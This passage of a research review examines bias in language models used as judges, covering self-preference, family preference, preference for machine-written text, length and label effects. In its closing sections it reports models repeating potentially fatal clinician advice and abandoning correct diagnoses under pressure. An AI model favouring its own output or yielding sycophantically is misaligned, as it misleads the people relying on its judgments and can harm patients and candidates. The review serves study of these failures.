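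Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this control, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen teams. They tested 16 models on nine datasets, among them models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance. Individual results varied a great deal:

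| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Left after subtracting the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The averages hide differences between judges. On mathematics, the average reduction was 99%, but it was over 100% for seven of the eleven judges, meaning that they preferred the stand-in's wrong answer to their own. Those seven offset Qwen2.5-72B, which kept more than a third of its measured bias, though on only 20 questions. The larger models tended to keep the most. The control therefore removes most of the evidence for self-preference in small models, but much less of it in some of the large models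 that people would choose as judges.

The control works only if the stand-in's answer is about as bad as the judge's, and losing to the same reference answer does not guarantee that. For instance, GPT-4's negative result could mean that the other models' summaries were better than its own, though still worse than the reference.

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. If it again arrives at 15, it will vote for 15 whoever wrote it, and a stand-in that answered 9 does not test for this. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The estimates were less precise but consistent with the main ones, which suggests that repeating a mistake does not fully explain the remaining bias.

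The control also weakened the evidence for a proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges backed fewer of their own wrong answers when they reasoned step by step first. With stand-ins as the baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found that such reasoning helped some judges but seemed to make the Qwen models more biased.

### The same answer, ranked by different judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges on the same answer, whereas Roytburg and colleagues change the answer and keep the judge. It also uses much newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical AI service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order, without the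 names of the models that wrote them.

For each answer,

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model.

If the outside judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is +2. The average over all judges was +1.22, and it was positive for every one of them:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer |
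|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 4.30 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 3.37 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 3.92 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 1.89 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 6.52 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 4.62 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 4.39 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 6.99 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why win rates are misleading. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually ranked it near the top too. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first less often, but the other judges supported that ranking much less.

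Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt hardly changed the average bias (+1.26 on a subset of questions). In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between +0.53 and +0.62. On 200 of the questions, the researchers told the judges which model had written each answer, and the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The judges evidently favoured their own answers even without being told who wrote them, so hiding the names would not solve the problem.

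A small part of the 1.22-place average lift comes from the ranking itself. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, it pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average. The ranks each answer gets from other judges are therefore a little too low. Correcting for this reduces the average lift to about 1.07 places.

Whether Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies to this design depends on the judge. An uncertain judge that guessed would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, the middle of the list. The other judges place Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so guessing alone would give it a bias of about +2.5. Uncertainty could easily explain the results for both Qwen judges. It cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, guessing would have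 produced a negative bias, because the other judges ranked their answers well above the middle.

But a judge can score its own answers highly without favoring them for being its own. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol consistently ranks one drug as the best first treatment. It will recommend that drug when it answers and reward the recommendation when it judges, but it might reward another model's answer just as much for recommending the same drug. Roytburg and colleagues' method could test this by giving Sol a matched answer from another model. Ansari and colleagues had no matched answers. Their physician review of the answers was also unfinished, so Sol may sometimes have been right to prefer its own. Their result is strong evidence that judges rate their own answers more highly than other judges do, but weaker evidence that those ratings are undeserved.

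### When physicians rank the same models

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 620 questions. In that earlier study, 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers in their own specialties. The answers came from four other models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

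The physicians rated GPT-5.5's answers lowest on all five criteria, including accuracy and clinical usefulness. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, particularly on those two criteria.

Feng and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

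A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. GPT-5.5 scored −0.200 on average, so it put more pairs in the opposite order to the physicians than in the same order. Gemini scored 0.467 and Claude 0.267. A panel of models scored −0.067, little better than GPT-5.5 alone.

Four systems make six pairs, so swapping one pair changes tau by a third, and part of the disagreement concerned systems other than GPT-5.5. The physicians did not always agree with one another. OpenEvidence, whose own product ranked first, ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. Still, GPT-5.5 rated highly the answers that specialists liked least, which is hard to explain as a judge recognising that its own answers were better. According to Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's models are the most widely used judges in medical AI benchmarking.

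### Wording, families and training data

If judges prefer their own model's answers because the wording is familiar, removing that wording should remove the preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote none of the text in these selections, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

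Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference shrank to 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. In this task, models with consistent tastes did not favour selections made to their own taste. This counts somewhat against the idea that Ansari and colleagues measured only consistent opinions, although a preference about stories may be weaker than a belief about medicine. It also suggests that self-preference is less of a danger when an adjudicator sees only the verdicts.

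Familiar wording could also lead a judge to favour its relatives. Ansari and colleagues found a family preference of +1.27 positions, but their figure includes judges ranking their own answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, excluded those. They had four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, judge each other's answers in pairs, and no judge saw text it had written itself. Their measure is

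family preference = support from the related judge − average support from the three unrelated judges.

Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges, a difference of about 7.6 points. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by amounts ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, would have mixed this preference with answer quality. It would have put Qwen at 16 points and Yi at roughly zero, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

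Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judges. Answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, and answers from other families about 4. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This result is correlational, but it fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation well.

Models from different developers can also be related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges can favour models trained on data that the judge generated. They called this preference leakage. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers often train one model on another's output. If a hospital bought a diagnostic model that another company had trained on GPT's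 answers, a GPT judge might favour it, and the hospital couldn't tell from the products' names that the two were related.

Preference leakage also complicates one of Chen, Wang and colleagues' results. They trained two different models on the same data and found that self-preference fell in both. The judges may have become fairer, or the two models may have come to write so similarly that each judge scored the other's answers more like its own. In the second case, both might still favour their shared style over anyone else's.

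### Checklists and corrections

Breaking a judgment into yes/no items might leave less room for preference. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on checklists whose items a computer could verify, for instance whether a program passes a certain test. They looked at items that an answer failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers.

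A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tests, ten of the twelve judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2, while GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, but its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own programs.

GPT-5 may fail mostly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to spot the failure. Pombal and colleagues therefore split the results by how difficult the programs were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, fell from 6 overall to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains much of that judge's overall ratio.

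On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective items, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. This figure is less certain because the reference standard was a majority vote of five models. On a test of following instructions, judges showed much less self-preference when they used checklists than when they chose between two answers, which is the usual form of adjudication.

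A judge might also defend its own work by refusing corrections. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for this in four mid-sized models. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, such as one to write everything in capitals, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix it. The same model then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family, which had not written the draft, also decided whether to accept the edit.

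Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points is in the opposite direction from self-preference, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −12.9 to +2.7, so there may be no difference. The comparison is also uneven, because the other models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they were reviewing, while the rates for models reviewing corrections to their own drafts stayed between 14% and 18%. The result is still useful evidence that a model that favours its own prose will not necessarily reject a specific, checkable correction to it. Frontier models and less clear-cut corrections remain untested.

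### The missing human answer

Nearly all of these experiments compare one model's answer with another's, and people take part only as graders. As with Rouillard and colleagues' comparison, a judge could therefore pass and still favour every model over an expert, because the controls remove any advantage that the judge gives to all models equally. Suppose a judge gives any machine-written answer an advantage of m over a human-written one, and gives its own answers an extra s. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, the judge's own answer gets m + s and the stand-in's gets m, so subtracting one from the other leaves only s. In Ansari and colleagues' rankings, all eight answers get m, so it cancels out.

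An expert's answer would face the whole of m + s, and measuring m requires giving the judge answers that people wrote.

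## Experiments that set human-written answers against machine-written ones

To test whether language models favour machine-written text in general, researchers ask them to choose between two unlabelled texts about the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. Because the model's text may be better, in most of these experiments researchers also ask people to choose from the same pairs.

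### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote competing versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the original description to a list of features, and each model wrote a new description from the list. For the papers, the models wrote a new abstract from the rest of the text.

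The same five models then recommended one item from each pair: a product to buy, a paper for a literature review, or a film. Each model chose from every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Machine text | Models choosing it | People choosing it | Difference |
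|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% | +53 points |
| GPT-4, paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | +17 points |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% | +12 points |
| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% | +37 points |
| GPT-3.5, paper abstracts | 60% | 49% | +11 points |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for machine-written text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's preference for the same text. They reason that if machine prose contained real signs of a better product, people would respond to them too.

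The product result is the most convincing. Frequent guessing would move a judge's choices towards 50%, but it could not move them from 36% to 89%. The film result is harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so the two summaries could differ in content as well as style.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Without a length instruction, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals, so the researchers told them to match the original length, and they roughly did. The models still chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than people did. But six people per type of item is a very small comparison group, and the researchers describe this part of their study as preliminary.

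### A shared taste or a taste for their own text?

Laurito and colleagues' data can also show whether the judges favoured their own text over other machine text, because all five models judged texts by all five. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 individual choices and calculated

own-model premium = average rate of choosing its own text over the human text − average rate of choosing another model's text over the human text.

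Since every model appears equally often as writer and as judge, this comparison cancels out differences in how well the models write and in how highly each judge rates machine text overall.

The premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +4.6). Such an experiment would detect a true premium of five points 97% of the time. By contrast, the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Nearly all of the human writers' disadvantage therefore came from a preference the models shared, so a judge from another company would have helped the writers very little.

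These models are old, and describing a product is different from answering a medical question, where the judge may already favor one answer. Either difference may explain why Ansari and colleagues measured a much larger self-preference in GPT-5.6 Sol. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question matters to its business.

Żatuchin's analysis also shows why reversing the order of the texts is only a partial remedy. A judge that always picks the first text will pick each side half the time, which hides any preference it has. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, order decided 72% of the pairs, and those pairs split evenly between the two sides. Because the model still chose its own description 63% of the time overall, it must have done so in nearly all of the remaining pairs.

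### Résumés

A hiring experiment tested nine models on 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models became common. Each model wrote a new opening summary for a résumé based on the rest of its text, then chose between its own summary and the original.

The researchers measured a model's bias as the probability that it chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the person's, after adjusting for features such as length, tone and sentence structure. GPT-4o's bias was 82 points, meaning it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The other large models scored between about 67 and 79 points, and the smallest model showed no such bias.

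These figures depend on how well the adjustment worked. The models had to write between 32 and 84 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries. About a quarter of the human summaries were shorter than that, some only a few words long, and a summary drawn from the whole résumé could easily be better than those. The researchers therefore also asked people to compare some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even where these people thought the job seeker's was better, although only three people judged each type of comparison.

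Preferences were weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own summary with another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. This fits Żatuchin's finding that the models mostly share a preference for machine-written text.

The researchers also simulated shortlisting. They put five candidates' résumés in a pool, each in a human-written and a machine-written version, and had a model choose four of the ten. Candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist when the model doing the choosing had written their summary.

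Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 61, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. A majority vote with two small models reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30 points. But replacing the small models with two coin flips would have reduced it to 41, because the coins would match half the time and then decide the vote whatever GPT-4o chose. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from adding noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognising good summaries.

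### Length as a cause

*The Unreliable Judges* investigates why language models prefer machine-written text when judging answers to free-text questions. It compares 71 human experts with six language models, both as writers and as judges. The models' preference was strong, but neither the experts nor the models could reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written an answer. The preference therefore did not depend on a source label or on recognising the author.

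The models' scores rose and fell with surface features of the answers, including length and variety of words, but the experts' scores did not. This correlation alone does not show that length raised the scores, because a longer answer may contain more correct information.

The researchers therefore shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions. An answer about insulin doses, for example, might end up under a question about a broken wrist. It would be useless there even if it were accurate, so its score should drop sharply. Short answers lost their high scores after the shuffle, but long answers kept theirs. The models were evidently giving credit for length without checking closely enough whether the answer addressed the question.

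A further test changed the judge instead of the answer. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. In a method called steering, researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a property such as wordiness, then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the model's output changes. The test indicated that wordiness was a major cause of the bias. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers directly manipulated the suspected cause.

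Together, these two tests are good evidence that answer length affects the judgments of the models tested. A judge choosing between two answers to the same question might be harder to fool, because an irrelevant answer is easier to spot beside a relevant one. In a real dispute, though, both answers would normally be relevant, and length could still determine which one the judge chooses.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) examined a large set of human choices between chatbot answers and found that people, like language models, tended to choose the longer one. When people preferred the shorter answer, the models often still chose the longer one.

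Newer results on answer length vary by judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred padded answers. Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges usually chose the longer one, as they should. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length effect of less than 0.011 across all its judges, while the order of the answers had an effect of more than 0.10 in two of them. That result comes from a single set of judging instructions, but it shows that judges don't always strongly prefer longer answers. Anyone planning to use a model as an adjudicator would have to test that model, preferably with the instructions it will get in use.

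### Experts who prefer the machine's answer

Experts often prefer the machine's text too, which is the strongest reply to the charge of bias. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen contract-law professors from fourteen US law schools. The professors wrote questions that first-year students might ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered some of them. NotebookLM could consult the course textbook.

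The professors then compared pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. Over 2,918 comparisons, the machines' answers beat the professors' 75.33% of the time on average. Every professor preferred the machines' answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time.

The professors could also flag an answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.53% of the machines' answers and 12.06% of their colleagues'. The share of answers flagged ranged from 1% to almost 40% across individual professors. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the machines, so the best professor roughly matched the machines. The 75% figure applies to an average professor writing a short answer for a study, so a hospital or court that picked its best expert might see a different result.

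Salinas and colleagues checked whether style could explain the professors' choices. They measured seven surface features, including length, organisation, reading ease and confidence of tone, and used them to predict which answer would win. Longer answers won more often, while answers that scored higher for reading ease won less often. But the machine-written answers won more often than these features predicted, so the professors were probably responding partly to the content. The measurements were crude. Reading ease, for example, came from a standard formula, and the analysis would count any aspect of style that the seven features missed as content.

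Physicians gave a similar verdict in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026). In this survey, 52 physicians ranked three unlabelled answers to patients' questions, one each from GPT-4, Meta AI and a physician. They placed GPT-4's answer above the physician's in 118 of 150 rankings. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the physician-written answers.

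This is weaker evidence than the law study. The physicians' answers came from a Reddit forum, where doctors reply to strangers in their spare time and might be less careful than in a clinic. The survey was small, over half of the respondents had practised for less than five years, and the invitation told them that the study compared physicians with AI. Respondents ranked the answers by how accurate and responsive they seemed, and the researchers did not check which answers were correct.

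Even so, the two studies suggest that not every preference for machine text is a fault that only machines have. If sixteen law professors choose the machine's answer three times out of four, a model judge that chooses it equally often is behaving much as they do.

### Experts who prefer the human's answer

Experts at a German university hospital had the opposite preference. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had them compare pairs of discharge summaries, which record a patient's treatment when the patient leaves hospital. A human wrote one summary in each pair and a Qwen model wrote the other. The experts favoured the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the machine's 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The model judge that the researchers selected for this comparison, gpt-oss-120b, favoured the human-written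 summary 66.3% of the time and the machine's 33.7%.

The machine's summaries therefore did much better with the model judge than with the experts, but this does not necessarily mean that the judge favoured them. If a judge were wrong about 30% of the time, whichever summary was better, the human-written summaries would win only about two-thirds of the time, because the experts nearly always preferred them and most of the judge's mistakes would therefore benefit the machine. Such mistakes help whichever side usually deserves to lose, so the same judge would have helped the professors in the law professors' comparisons.

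The error gap can distinguish bias from unreliability. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time, whether the human or the machine text is better, is unreliable but has an error gap of zero, so it shows no bias toward either.

Pakull and colleagues offer further evidence of bias, though their test may have at least partly measured a preference for position. They showed each pair of summaries to six judges in both orders and found that reversing the order shifted verdicts towards the machine's summary more often than towards the human's. A judge that favours whichever text comes first would produce the same pattern when the human-written summary moved from first place to second.

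Their separate scoring results fit the evidence about length better. On a five-point scale for succinctness, gpt-oss-120b scored machine-written summaries of clinical reports an average of 1.31 points higher than the experts did. It also rated the summaries as more accurate than the experts did. A judge that cannot detect excess length is likely to treat extra words as harmless, or even as a merit.

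The researchers attribute the judges' preference to features common in machine-written text, rather than to self-recognition. The Qwen model that wrote the discharge summaries was also one of the judges, and other judges changed their verdicts in favour of its summaries more often than it did. This finding agrees with Żatuchin's result, though the finding depends on the same order test.

### Agreement with experts

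Developers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with experts. Salinas and colleagues compared the judgments of Meta's Llama-4 Maverick with those of the majority of the law professors, and found it about as reliable as the professor who agreed most with the others. They then used it to judge more models' answers against the professors' answers. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model beat the professors on average.

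This is good evidence that Maverick can reproduce the professors' general preferences, but weaker evidence that it would settle a dispute fairly. A judge that always chose the machine's answer, without reading either, would agree with an individual professor in about 75% of the comparisons between people and machines. The other comparisons, where the professor preferred a colleague's answer, are more informative, and a judge could get most of them wrong and still look reliable overall.

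OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models' work with that of professionals on realistic tasks from their jobs. Experts from each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. To save time, OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. On 220 tasks, it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

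Coming within five points of human agreement is impressive for work this complex, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's disagreements favoured the professional or the model. Suppose experts prefer the professional's work in 50 of 100 comparisons and the model's in the other 50. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time disagrees in 34. Its result would still be 50–50 if those disagreements split evenly, but the model would win 84 to 16 if they all went in its favour.

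### Preference and correctness

When people and models both prefer machine text, the preference is unlikely to come from something that only models respond to, such as how predictable the wording is to them. The text may be better, or people and models may be persuaded in the same ways. The law professors' choices suggest that both explanations are partly right, since longer answers tended to win but length did not fully explain the wins.

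When the goal is to help a student, a teacher's preference is a sensible way to choose between two explanations, especially in law, where opposing answers can both be good. A dispute over whether a patient has cancer is different because one answer is wrong, however well it is explained. The professors' flags for harmful answers come closer to measuring correctness, but they are still opinions formed by reading the same text.

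Using people as the baseline can also hide a bias. Suppose the expert is right in half of a set of disputes and the AI is right in the other half. A human adjudicator and a model adjudicator both find the AI's explanations more persuasive, and each sides with the AI 75% of the time, whether or not it is correct. The model has no bias by Laurito and colleagues' measure, because it chooses the machine's text as often as the human does. Yet both adjudicators wrongly side with the AI in 75% of the disputes where the expert is right, and wrongly side with the expert in only 25% of those where the AI is right, an error gap of 50 points.

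## Experiments that change who is said to have given the answer

An adjudicator often knows which answer came from the expert and which from the AI system. A source label is a statement, true or false, of who gave an answer. Researchers measure its effect by changing the label while keeping the answers the same. Model judges tend to favour machine-written text when it is unlabelled, but labelling it as machine-written often makes them judge it less favourably.

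### The same text under different labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Thirteen language models and 556 people then chose which version matched the style better. The versions had no labels, true labels, or swapped labels that presented GPT-4's text as Queneau's and vice versa.

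| Labels | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| True | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping the true labels moved the models by 34.3 points and the people by 13.7. The effect on the models was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

Labels affected choices even where a simple rule should have settled the question. One of the styles bans the letter "e". The human translation of Queneau follows this rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labeled, but in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human. People, by contrast, were less likely to choose it under the false label.

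*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that people and model judges trust the same information more under a human label than under an AI label. But some models barely react to labels. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. People rated comments containing a fallacy 3.35 on average under a human label and 2.53 under an AI label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that naming a person or a language model as the source changed four models' agreement with a statement by less than 1%.

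The type of task may explain part of the difference. Nahar and colleagues' models rated one comment at a time, whereas Haverals and Martin's chose between two texts with opposite labels. Adjudication also involves choosing between answers, and a label that barely changes a rating could still decide a close choice.

### Wrong answers from experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) removed style altogether by showing models only yes/no verdicts. It tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements.

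Each model first answered every question on its own. It then answered again with an extra sentence in the prompt, for example that nine domain experts had all answered no. The sentence attributed the answer to one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other language models. The researchers invented these sources and picked the answer at random, so it was right about half the time regardless of who was said to have given it.

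When a group of nine was unanimously wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer this often:

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same influence as nine models.

The models would have given some of these wrong answers without the group. On BoolQ, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of the questions when they answered alone, so a model that ignored the group would still have matched a wrong verdict about that often. Wrong verdicts from other models therefore raised this rate by only about five percentage points, while those from experts raised it by about 25.

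### One expert against one model

The second experiment most closely resembles adjudication. The prompt attributed one answer to a human and the other to a language model. Every question appeared in two versions, one in which the human was right and one in which the language model was. Bajaj and Tiganj then counted which side the adjudicating model moved to when it abandoned the answer it had given on its own.

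| Human described as | Dataset | Answers that changed | Changes towards the human | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | BoolQ | 7.1% | 91.2% | −12 points |
| Expert | StrategyQA | 7.1% | 94.7% | −13 points |
| Expert | ETHICS | 12.7% | 81.3% | −16 points |
| Friend | BoolQ | 4.1% | 39.8% | +2 points |
| Friend | StrategyQA | 4.0% | 37.9% | +2 points |
| Friend | ETHICS | 9.5% | 27.9% | +8 points |

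The error gaps are not in the paper, but they follow from its percentages. Four models answered two versions of 300 questions, which makes 2,400 answers per dataset. A model that always kept its original answer would side with the human in one version of each question and with the other model in the other version, for a total of 1,200 each. On BoolQ, 171 answers changed when the human was an expert, 156 towards the expert and 15 towards the other model. The expert therefore won 1,341 disputes, or 55.9%. Since each side was right in exactly half of the disputes,

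error gap = 1 − 2 × share of disputes the human wins = 1 − 2 × 0.559 = −0.12.

The gap is negative because the adjudicators' mistakes favoured the expert. It is also fairly small, and an expert who won 56% of the disputes instead of 50% would hardly notice the difference. The models were less deferential than a figure like 91.2% suggests, because they changed few answers.

The label had a larger effect on the models' confidence than on their answers. Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities that Llama gave to "yes" and "no". On BoolQ, when the expert was wrong and the other model right, the labels still multiplied the odds Llama gave to the expert's answer by about 20 on average. Llama was presumably so sure of most of its answers that even this did not change them. On harder questions, where a model is less sure, the same label could change the outcome of many more disputes.

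When a friend replaced the expert, more of the changes favoured the other model, so the models were deferring to expertise rather than to humans in general. The experiment never described the machine as an expert, so it compares a person presented as an expert with a program that was not. A hospital's AI system might have a much more impressive description than "an LLM".

Two of the four models are small, cheap versions, and all four are more than a year old. The experiments also gave them only verdicts, not full written answers. With full answers, the label might sway the models towards the expert while the writing style swayed them towards the AI, and these results do not show which effect would be stronger.

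### Clinicians' opinions

Real clinicians give reasons as well as verdicts. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examines how those reasons affect a model's diagnosis. The study used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. The variants differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

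Each model first read only the case and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then read the case again with a clinician's list and was told to make its own analysis. In the expert condition, the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. In the adversarial condition, the list omitted the correct diagnosis, and its next steps were ones an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

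The expert's list raised the share of runs in which the model named the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with gains in all 21 variants. The adversarial list lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, with statistically significant drops in 14 variants. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning showed no drop.

The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. The adversarial list only left that diagnosis out, so a model that had already found it could keep it. The results therefore don't show that models gain more from good advice than they lose from bad.

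The models also copied dangerous advice. Other clinicians had rated how much harm each wrong next step could do. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician dispute the model's chosen diagnosis, arguing for the correct one when the model was wrong and for a plausible but incorrect one when it was right. A good adjudicator would change its diagnosis in the first case and keep it in the second.

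| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o and Llama changed their answers almost regardless of who was right. More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. The difference between how often it was corrected and how often it was misled fell from 41 points to 20, so it seems to have become less likely to change its answer but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. However, the two rates come from different cases, and the cases that GPT-5 got wrong were probably harder.

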